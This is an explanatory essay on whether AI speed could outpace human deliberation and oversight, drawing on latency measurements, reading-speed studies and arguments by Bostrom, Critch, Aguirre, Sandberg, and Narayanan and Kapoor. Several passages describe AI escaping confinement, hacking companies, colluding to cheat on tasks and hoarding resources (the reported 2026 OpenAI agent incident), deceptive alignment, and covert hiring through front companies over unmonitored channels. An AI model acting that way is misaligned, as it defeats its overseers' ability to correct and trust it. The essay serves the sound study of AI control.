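# Could AI predict or shape events faster than people can deliberate, and what would that mean for control?

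## What speed, prediction and control mean in this question

Computers respond to many events in far less time than a person needs to notice them. Trading programs react to a price change in millionths of a second, and protective devices on a power grid detect a damaged line before anyone in the control room has seen a warning. These systems follow narrow rules. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that can reason might do more if it had access to networks and connected devices (physical objects such as meters, cameras, heaters or vehicles that take data or commands over a network). It might foresee events and steer them while the people responsible for it were still working out what had happened.

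The debate often centres on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some writers hold that the speed of such a system would by itself take control away from people. Others reply that experiments, factories and institutions take time, however fast anyone thinks. Still others point to ordinary automation, which already acts faster than people can respond.

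Part of the disagreement comes from treating four separate questions as one: how fast a system thinks, how well it predicts events, how much it can influence them, and whether others can correct it in time. A strong result on one is little evidence about the others. A weather model computes tomorrow's rain far faster than a meteorologist could by hand, but it has no influence on the rain. Influence doesn't require prediction either, since a virus can change the course of a year without foreseeing anything.

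### What "fast" means

Latency is the time between an event and a system's response to it. Throughput is how much work all copies of the system, running in parallel, do per unit of time. A thousand copies of an AI model can summarise a thousand reports in the time one copy takes to summarise one, which multiplies throughput by a thousand but does not change latency.

Keeping up with many messages can conflict with responding quickly to each one. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied more than a year of data from the CME, a large American futures exchange. Splitting the work on each message among several processor cores keeps a slower trading system from falling behind in a burst, but each handover between cores adds a small delay to every message.

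A machine can be hard to supervise because it produces too much to check (high throughput) or because it acts before a person can react, for example within a millisecond (low latency). Adding more human checkers helps with the first problem but not the second, because it doesn't shorten anyone's reaction time.

The speed-up factor is how many times faster a system does a given mental task than a skilled person. It varies by task, even for one machine. According to the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, a language model writes perhaps 20 times as fast as a quick typist, while a computer multiplies large whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person. A claim such as "AI thinks a million times faster" is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

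### Why a chip's clock rate is not the speed of thought

Very large speed-up factors often come from comparing hardware. Connections between nerve cells typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that a machine would think ten million to a billion times faster than a person.

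Erdil rejects the comparison because a single tick accomplishes almost nothing. On Nvidia's A100 chip, access to even the nearest store of data takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation of a language model is the multiplication of large tables of numbers (matrices). The chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any such multiplication, and around 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the hardware well. A large model has on the order of 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must wait for earlier results. The time for one pass through the model is then:

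200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

Each pass takes 20 milliseconds, or tens of millions of clock ticks, and yields one token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Each user therefore gets 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many users at the same time, but it can't give any of them the next token sooner, because every token depends on the ones before it.

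Erdil made this estimate when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, and it still fits recent models. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis measured that Anthropic model, released in September 2026, at 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on how much effort the user selects. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 45 to 49 for OpenAI's model of that name, released the same month, and an earlier measurement was 54. Chips have improved since Erdil's essay, so developers have probably used much of the gain to run larger models and serve more users instead of producing text faster.

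For comparison, Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about four words a second. Most people read between 175 and 300 words a minute. Practice won't change this much, because the eye stops about four times a second and takes in seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. Reading above 1,000 words a minute severely reduces understanding.

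Tokens convert to words only roughly. At a cautious 0.4 words per token, Claude Fable 5.1 writes five to seven times as fast as a person reads, and at the more usual 0.75, ten to thirteen times as fast. Erdil describes 50 tokens a second as "not too far from human reading speed", which overstates how fast people read a little. Erdil also concludes that models do not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, partly because the brain performs about as much arithmetic per second as an H100. That argument concerns capacity, but a supervisor has to deal with elapsed time, and by that measure the model is faster, by a factor closer to ten than to a million.

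The gap between how fast models write and how fast people read can also widen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode for the newer model that is up to 2.5 times quicker at double the price. AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) lists a far higher speed of 17,000 tokens a second, thousands of times reading speed, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model running on a chip built for it.

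In the discussion under Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips described an extreme version of this idea, in which every connection in a model has its own circuitry. Such a model could run one or two million times faster than a brain, but one with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. A commenter objected that signals need time to cross so much hardware, which would slow the whole machine. The engineer answered that designers could spread the circuits over thousands of chips with optical links, but the two did not agree on how much delay the links would add. The engineer also conceded that slower, shared hardware earns far more money. So far, no one has demonstrated million-fold speed with a capable model.

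### How long whole steps and tasks take

Leading models take longer to do something useful than their tokens per second suggest, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra begins its answer after about 3 seconds at the lowest effort setting and after 200 seconds at the highest. The faster setting gives worse results, scoring 43 on the company's index of difficult tasks, compared with 57 at the highest setting. GPT-6 Astra takes between 3.1 and 19.2 minutes to complete a whole task from that index. The highest-scoring model in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in November 2026 averaged 41.5 minutes a task.

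These times cover only the model's computation, as Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines them. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions) also waits for web pages to load and programs to finish. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI estimated from simulations of latency that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these figures shows how AI's speed compares with a skilled person's, because none comes with the time that person would need for the same task.

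In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delays. The participants knew what was coming and had only one possible response, so this is close to the minimum time a person needs to act. People need more time when they have to decide what to do, especially if they have to decide as a group.

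| Event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A trading system reads a market message and prepares an order | A few to a few tens of microseconds | Maciejewski |
| A protection relay on a power grid detects a fault | About 15 to 40 milliseconds | Rule of thumb: one or two cycles of alternating current |
| A person presses a button at an expected signal | 0.2 seconds | Woods and colleagues |
| A leading AI model starts its answer, a rough stand-in for one step of an agent | 3 to 200 seconds | Artificial Analysis |
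| A person reads a page of 500 words | About 2 minutes | Brysbaert's average rate |
| A standing committee reaches its next scheduled decision | About 6 weeks | The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, eight regular meetings a year |
| A legislature passes a complex law | More than 3 years | The European Union's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, in force in August 2024 |

The table spans about thirteen powers of ten. The last two rows are examples, and emergencies can shorten them a great deal. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve cut rates at unscheduled meetings, and the US Congress passed a very large relief package within weeks. Deliberation has no fixed speed, but it has never come close to the speeds in the upper rows.

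Perhaps surprisingly, the systems that act in microseconds are simple, while AI models that reason take seconds or minutes per step, which is a human timescale. Small models are quicker, and the fastest in Artificial Analysis' comparison starts its answer in 0.19 seconds, about as long as a button press. But a slow model can write a fast program and run it, after which the program's latency determines how quickly it acts. For an overseer, this may matter more than any plausible increase in tokens per second.

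### What it means to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway. By this definition, astronomers don't control the sunrise, even though they can predict it to the second, because it would happen anyway. Winning the lottery once doesn't count as control either, because the winner could not do it reliably.

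Reaching a goal reliably takes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which engineers call feedback control. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again. The loop needs enough power as well as accurate measurement. If the heater is too weak for the winter, the office gets cold however well the thermostat works.

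People in an office control the temperature without approving each switch of the heating, because they chose the setting and can change it. People can control a fast automatic process without matching its speed at every step, but it must keep serving a goal they set, and they must be able to notice and step in when it stops doing so. The feedback delay is the time they need to notice a deviation, decide and act. Whether a delay is tolerable depends on how quickly the deviation grows in the meantime.

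A person can have one of two roles in such a loop. With a human in the loop, the system must wait for a person to approve each action. A programming agent that asks before running any command works this way, and its latency can't fall below that of the person who answers. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. The agent then runs at full speed, and the person can't prevent what it does during the feedback delay.

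At the reading speeds given earlier, a model writing 62 tokens a second produces another six to twelve pages while a supervisor reads one page of an agent's log. If a supervisor in the loop falls behind, the system has to wait, unless the backlog leads the supervisor to approve actions without thinking. A supervisor on the loop who falls behind reads about actions after the system has taken them and moved on.

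### Steering without seeing far ahead

A system can shape events without predicting them. A thermostat, for example, has no weather forecast and no information about when someone will open a window. When a window opens and the room cools a little, the sensor registers the drop and the heating comes on. The temperature stays near 20°C because the correction arrives before the room has drifted far.

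The same thermostat would work poorly in an old stone building where underfloor heating takes six hours to warm the room. If the sensor registers cold in the morning, the heat arrives in the afternoon, when the weather may already be warm. Someone who wants the room comfortable at nine in the morning has to start the heating at three, based on a forecast of the morning's temperature. The forecast has to reach about as far ahead as the delay in the loop.

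Speed and foresight can therefore partly substitute for each other. A system that senses and acts quickly can steer events with little knowledge of the future, so limits on prediction do not necessarily limit its influence. A slow overseer, such as a committee that meets every six weeks, has to anticipate what a fast system might do before the next meeting or arrange in advance for something faster to respond.

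## The view that speed alone would take control away from people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence", a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. The simplest example is a computer emulation of a whole human brain on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the central passage, in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend drops a teacup, the fall seems to last several hours to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which can order a replacement and read a couple of scientific papers before the cup lands.

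Most of these figures come from simple division. At 10,000 times human speed, four years of work on a thesis would take three and a half hours. The teacup example is a little exaggerated, because a cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at that speed. At a speed-up factor of ten, roughly the gap between how fast leading models write and how fast people read, the fall would feel like four and a half seconds, which is long enough to see what is happening but not to do much else.

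*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, of which speed is only one. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on work that splits into parts. In the guide's example, a person at ten times normal speed finds a fact online ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side are only a bit quicker than one. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice, however long they spend. Bostrom expects that each form could eventually produce the others, so a machine that started with only speed might later gain the other two.

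The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a similar comparison using a slow-motion film of people on a station platform as a train pulls in. Critch found that listeners who ask how AI could go wrong usually want a single story, then think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. So Critch first shows them the film, then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world that decide and act ten million times faster than people, and to which humans would look like plants or rocks. A commenter in *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* calculates that such systems would experience ten million years for every year of human history.

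The film itself slows events far less, by a factor of 26, because it was shot at about 1,300 frames a second and plays at 50. Even so, the people on the platform look almost frozen. Critch tried the comparison on about 30 people and believed it made them more thoughtful. That is some evidence that the comparison persuades people, but not that AI will run that fast. The figure of ten million comes from comparing chips with nerve cells, a comparison Erdil rejects.

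### Where the estimate of 10,000 comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, start from the same hardware but allow for a large loss along the way. They explain the estimate in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor switches, one after another, to do the work of a single nerve impulse. Then:

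1,000,000,000 switches per second ÷ 1,000 switches per impulse ÷ 100 impulses per second = 10,000

Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 steps a generous allowance. A machine could record only whether each nerve cell is firing and use fixed circuits to work out which cells fire next. It would run at full transistor speed, but it would probably be too crude to think, and it couldn't learn. The allowance leaves room for impulses that vary in strength and interact along their path. It doesn't include the work of deciding whether a cell should fire. Nobody knows how many steps that takes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it were well over 1,000.

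They present this as an argument about what physics permits, and it is a reasonable one. It is much weaker as a forecast for any particular machine because, like the clock-rate comparison, it leaves out the time data takes to move between memory and processor. The supplement says that existing hardware would be enough for minds "overwhelmingly faster than biological minds", but nobody has built a machine that wires existing transistors together in this way.

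The discussion that works out Critch's ten million years also includes a more cautious version of the argument. If chips are ten million times faster than the brain, and AI developers are 100,000 times worse than evolution at organising the work, AI would still be 100 times faster than the brain. This estimate still starts from the hardware ratio, but it leaves far more room for error. None of these comparisons shows how large the speed-up has to be before people lose control.

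### The argument as four premises

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote out the reasoning step by step in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. In slightly simplified form, the premises are:

1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
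2. Faster change reduces people's ability to exert meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. The events that matter could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably turn out badly by human standards.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise. The second is hard to deny, but it describes a matter of degree, as AI Impacts' example of a braking car shows. A driver who needs one second to react travels 28 metres before touching the brake at 100 kilometres an hour, and 56 metres at 200. The faster driver has less control but still has some, and can regain more by leaving a longer gap. The third premise holds only if control shrinks almost to nothing. That depends on how much damage can build up during the feedback delay, and on whether anything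 faster than a person is working on people's behalf. AI Impacts lists the latter among the counterarguments, since AI will probably also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them.

The fourth premise is also open to doubt because, as AI Impacts notes, it isn't clear that deliberate steering has had much to do with the survival of civilisation so far. This is a doubt about how bad a loss of control would be, so someone who accepts it can still think the loss is likely.

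AI Impacts separates four meanings of speed in the first premise, which lead to different worries. In one, AI systems act faster than the people they replace, as Bostrom and Critch describe. In another, new AI systems arrive faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did. Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, worries that there may be too little time between the first serious warning signs and highly capable systems for research and policy to absorb the evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, share this concern. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen calls for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

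The two remaining meanings are that AI could produce other technologies unusually fast, and that society could then change unusually fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists drone swarms and new biological weapons among the technologies that might arrive in such a period.

These slower kinds of speed make the argument more robust. Someone can reject the idea of a mind a million times faster than a human's and still accept that one year is too short for legislatures, since the European Union needed more than three to pass its AI Act. But different kinds of speed need different remedies, because a longer development period gives lawmakers time to prepare but doesn't help a supervisor stop an action that takes a millisecond.

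### The chief executive at one fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, makes the case with a far smaller speed-up factor. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, asks readers to imagine a human chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. For that person:

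365 company days ÷ 50 = 7.3 days

8 hours of sleep × 50 = 400 company hours, or about 17 days

A company year passes in about a week. While the executive sleeps for a night, the company does 17 days of continuous work, equal to ten 40-hour weeks. An executive who works eight hours a day has 58 hours to make every decision for a company year, or a little over one hour for each company week. If the executive spent that time only reading, at the average adult speed, they would get through about 32 pages.

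The head of an ordinary firm with 50 employees also faces 50 hours of staff work for every hour of their own, and people run such firms without much trouble. The slow executive faces the same volume of work but keeps staff waiting much longer. If each takes ten minutes over a question, the ordinary executive holds someone up for ten minutes, while the slow one holds the company up for more than eight hours.

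Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, writes in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 435*, that the staff then develop well-meaning ways to work around the executive and move more and more authority to themselves. They do this because waiting for each decision holds up the company. The executive keeps the title but no longer makes the decisions, even though nobody has rebelled. Clark finds the comparison "quite persuasive".

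Under Aguirre's demanding standard for control, people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A speed gap damages some of these abilities more than others. People may act too late to override a decision or stop an emergency, and they understand less of what the system does because there is too much to follow. But they can set goals and boundaries slowly and in advance, provided that the system keeps to them. Executives govern companies largely this way, through budgets, contracts and rules about who may sign what.

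Aguirre thinks that even an AI system whose aims perfectly matched those of its overseers would be so much faster and more complex than people that their control over it would be "either impossible or meaningless". That conclusion depends on how control is defined. By the definition that Chin and colleagues use, an executive is still in control if the staff reliably carry out the executive's goals and accept changes to them. Aguirre would answer that an executive who can't follow the staff's decisions can't tell whether they are carrying out those goals or accepting the changes.

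But Aguirre's case also depends on more than speed. In the comparison, the executive can take in only so much information, and the executive's goals differ from the company's. Aguirre also accepts that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers built formally verified systems (whose properties they can prove mathematically) with extreme care and expanded their abilities gradually. That approach couldn't work if speed alone made control impossible.

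### What the argument needs besides speed

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI may gain a decisive advantage by being far superior on only one or two dimensions. They point to the Spanish conquistadors, who overcame large societies even though there was no real difference in brains between the two sides. The example also shows that conquest requires motive and equipment, since the conquistadors wanted to conquer and arrived with ships, steel and horses.

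For speed to take control away from people, a system must also have goals that conflict with theirs, or at least act as if it did. Otherwise people may lose track of its decisions and still get the results they asked for. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, treat this as a separate step in *The Problem* (2025). They argue that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and then that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* adds two conditions for a deliberate takeover, and a system can be extremely fast without meeting either. It must choose a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to a takeover, and it must see a realistic chance of success.

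A fast AI also needs a way to act. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the writer Gwern Branwen considers a room, borrowed from a Japanese cartoon, in which a person gets extra time to think while little time passes outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it, and none that would change the world, but thinks an AI wouldn't face most of the drawbacks, or could reduce them, and so could use the extra speed quite effectively. A system with network access could, for example, write programs, send messages and pay people to do physical work. It would still have to wait for those people and, as Sandberg (2018) notes, for large machinery that responds slowly.

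The remaining condition concerns the overseers, who lose control to a faster system most easily when they must respond to each event as it comes. The reading guide to Bostrom's book uses the example of a shoplifter in a branch of Target, an American chain. The company as a whole makes decisions slowly, but an employee can step in at once because someone worked out the procedures and incentives months or years before. People can control fast events through slow deliberation in this way if they foresee roughly what might happen. The view that speed removes control is therefore strongest for events that nobody prepared for, and a system that makes its own plans is more likely to cause such events.

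### Why fast software hasn't already taken control

If speed alone took control away from people, it would have done so long ago, because people have used software far faster than themselves for decades. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* objects that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. Computers outpace people at multiplication by a wider factor than any in Bostrom's examples, and nobody worries about losing control because of it.

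The usual reply is that such software doesn't choose its own goals or plans. A person decides what to multiply and what to do with the answer, and the program can't do anything else. An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, so a supervisor can't know in advance what it will do. A system that also acquired its own goals would differ even more from a calculator.

Recent events support part of this reply. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their confines in May 2026, soon reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources, following plans that nobody had given them. It is less clear whether they had goals of their own, since cheating on a task can be a way of pursuing an assigned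 goal. Speed also seems to have mattered less than Bostrom's or Critch's picture suggests, because the events unfolded over weeks.

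## The view that physical and social processes limit what speed can achieve

In a reply to Critch, Nikita Sokolsky accepts that an AI may one day make any given decision at least 100 times faster than a person, but doubts that it could get things done 100 times faster. A drone can fly and turn only as fast as its motors allow, however quickly its controller makes decisions. Faster decisions also don't speed up deliveries, laboratory experiments or any people whose help the system needs. The system may also lack information, because people who want to hide their plans can meet in a room without electronics.

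A commenter on *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch's post presenting the film, considers a military drone that must wait for a human operator's approval before it fires. Replacing the operator with an AI removes that wait, but the drone still has to aim, fly to its next position, refuel, rearm and undergo repairs. Flying faster would hardly help, because a moving object's energy grows with the square of its speed. A drone 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy, and nobody builds drones to withstand that.

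Another commenter thinks Sokolsky overstates the importance of hidden information. If one side in a war could act on only four days a year, the commenter argues, having a perfectly secure meeting room would hardly make up for the lost time.

### Which tasks faster computing speeds up

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined "time compression", the shrinking time that computers need for a task, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). He expects computing to become many orders of magnitude faster, because present machines are far from the physical limits. Tasks that are mostly calculation gain the most. A weather forecast, for example, becomes useful when it takes a few hours to compute instead of years.

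Other tasks gain much less. Developers find many faults in a program only when people use it, so a faster computer doesn't bring those faults to light much sooner. Communication is already close to its limit, the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of that speed, and a message from London to New York and its reply cover roughly 11,100 kilometres:

11,100 km ÷ 210,000 km per second = 53 milliseconds

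A signal delay of about 54 milliseconds between parts of a system would feel like nine minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, and like 15 hours at a million times human speed. A very fast system must therefore be physically small, or its parts must work for long stretches without exchanging signals.

Sensors have limits too. A camera that takes 1,000 times as many frames a second collects a thousandth of the light in each, and at high enough frame rates random noise obscures the image. A system that decides sooner also has less evidence, so Sandberg suggests that the real limit on decision speed may be how much uncertainty is acceptable.

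### How much waiting limits a project

Sandberg uses the idea of a critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. One processor needs 1,023 additions in a row to sum 1,024 numbers. 512 processors can do it in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one number is left. More processors wouldn't help, because each round needs the results of the round before.

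The same reasoning applies to a project that involves people and machines. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, of which 10 are thinking and 90 are waiting for experiments. Then:

total time = 90 days + 10 days ÷ speed-up factor

Even infinitely fast thought leaves 90 days, so it shortens the project by only 10%. This is a form of Amdahl's law, which sets the same kind of limit on what extra processors can achieve. The result depends heavily on the share of the work that is thinking:

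| Share of a 100-day project that is thinking | Length if thought is 10 times faster | Length if thought takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 days | 90 days |
| 50% | 55 days | 50 days |
| 90% | 19 days | 10 days |
| 99% | 11 days | 1 day |

The calculation assumes the plan stays the same. Suppose the 90 days of waiting come from nine experiments of ten days each. If the experiments don't depend on one another, a team with nine laboratories can run them at once and wait only ten days.

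Even experiments that depend on earlier results can sometimes run side by side. If each of nine experiments has two possible outcomes, and the outcome determines which experiment comes next, the team might need any of 511 experiments (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, up to 256). It could run all 511 at once and then pick out the nine that mattered. That also takes ten days, but it requires 57 times as many experiments, and enough laboratories and money to run them. This approach fails when an experiment needs the physical product of the one before, as in breeding nine generations of mice.

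A fast thinker could also redesign the project to need fewer experiments. If simulations made six of the nine experiments unnecessary, 30 days of waiting would remain, even with a single laboratory. The 10% bound therefore holds for a fixed plan but is much weaker if the planner can change it.

### When people are the slow step

Another way to shorten a project is to stop waiting for people. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the speed of an interaction, which gives fast systems an incentive to deal mostly with each other and limit human contact. A commenter under Critch's post finds Sokolsky's point about dependence on people "more worrying than reassuring", because systems that can work around people will have an advantage over those that can't. Removing delays can also reduce human control, since the steps that slow a system down are often the ones where people can intervene.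 For example, an operator who must approve each shot slows a drone down but can also stop it from firing.

Sandberg thus expects computing to move faster than oversight even if much of the physical world stays slow. A "cybernetic gap" opens when a system works faster than those who control it can follow, and an "ethical gap" when it works faster than people can decide what goals it should serve. Sandberg compares the cybernetic gap to the problem of an empire that loses a province because rebels can raise an army before troops arrive from the capital. Empires could respond by giving local governors the power to act at once. An overseer can similarly delegate to fast automation, but then has to make sure the automation responds to the right things.

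### Short tasks and long-range strategy

Unpredictable events may limit an AI as much as slow machinery. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass present human performance in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. They call such goals short-term because people can judge a program or a bridge design on its merits once it is finished. People can't judge a ten-year strategy for a company or a country with confidence until they have carried it out.

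Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns over longer periods, because forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Beyond the prediction horizon, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone guessing from long-run averages.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They expect the second to have little or no advantage in strategy. A hostile AI with long-term plans would likewise face people equipped with AI tools, so the contest would be more even than Critch's comparison of humans with plants suggests.

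Part of the evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of large firms 0.85 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average. This is weak evidence about AI. The differences in scores may reflect how people enter these jobs, since doctors have to pass demanding exams and mayors have to win elections. The tests also don't measure abilities beyond the human range.

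Another argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A system rewarded only at the end of the longer task would therefore have almost nothing to learn from. Rewards for intermediate steps can ease the problem. Barak and Edelman also wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and simple settings, but developers now routinely use it to train models that reason and act as agents.

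One reader objected that an AI needs only a single long-range plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such plan fails. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, a commenter raised deceptive alignment. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training, because doing so keeps the training from changing that goal. Such a system could be dangerous without being a better strategist than people. A system that corrects itself quickly also may not need a ten-year plan to have lasting influence.

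### Slow adoption, and power as distinct from intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New methods must first become products. People then have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each of these stages limits how fast AI can change the economy.

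Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. AI developers face similar delays when mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as quickly as safety allowed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra sums up the causes as the wait for real-world data and people's reluctance to be experimented on.

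Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, people can keep a very capable AI from becoming powerful by limiting what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superhuman speed irrelevant to most work. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

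Adoption figures support both sides. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. Narayanan and Kapoor had responded to a similar figure, that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, by pointing out that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

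The pace of adoption also varies by field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the absence of economy-wide effects could mean either that adoption is slow or that AI is in the early phase of a technology whose gains arrive late, as electricity's did. The same review describes the view that highly capable AI could remove some barriers itself by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job.

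### Digital work, hired help and the events of 2026

Purely digital work involves few of the waits that Sokolsky describes. A program that looks for security flaws in other software needs no deliveries and can often test an idea in seconds. Such work belongs near the bottom of the table above, where faster thought greatly shortens a project.

Commenters under Critch's post imagine an AI that gets physical work done by talking to thousands of people at once, earning money from many remote jobs and hiring staff through front companies. If one call in 100 succeeds and each takes ten minutes, a single caller needs nearly 17 hours to make 100 calls, while 100 copies of an AI need ten minutes. But the person who agrees still works at human speed and may become suspicious. The commenters also note that a covert scheme like this would first need unmonitored channels.

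The OpenAI agents that broke out and hacked other companies in 2026 partly test these views. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. That requirement can slow the spread of a product, but it doesn't restrain agents that take access nobody gave them. In such cases, their other defence, hardening the systems that an attacker might target, matters more.

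The same events partly fit Barak and Edelman's view. They expected AI to become good at hacking, and one might expect a system trained to score well on each task separately to cheat. They doubted that such training would produce far-reaching plans, which fits less well with groups of agents gathering resources over several weeks. But a few weeks of hacking is still far from the years-long strategy at which they expect AI to have little advantage.

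Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement has also shifted. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said their argument would hold even if AI improved its own design, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named self-improvement as a possible cause. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan maintained that human and organisational change would set the pace more than AI's abilities. They also announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks, and listed the prospects of self-improvement among the matters that need evidence.

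## The view that ordinary fast automation already acts beyond human response

Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to automate the fast part of a process while people keep control of the whole. A third view is based on cases where this arrangement failed with software far simpler than today's AI models. It holds that people can lose control to fast programs that follow fixed rules and react to one another, even if nobody intends harm. Most of the evidence comes from financial markets.

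### Four requirements of control

Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, and argue that it has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. They need a working feedback loop, like a thermostat's. The loop needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, a condition the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". The goals of the system's parts must also fit well enough with the goals of the whole. If any of the four is missing, people lose at least some control.

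Speed mostly affects capacity. A thermostat with a powerful heater can't keep a room warm if it measures the temperature only once a year. A guard who passes a door every three minutes gives an intruder about two and a half minutes to force it. Volume can also exhaust capacity. An office that can answer one freedom-of-information request may miss the legal deadline if 1,000 arrive together.

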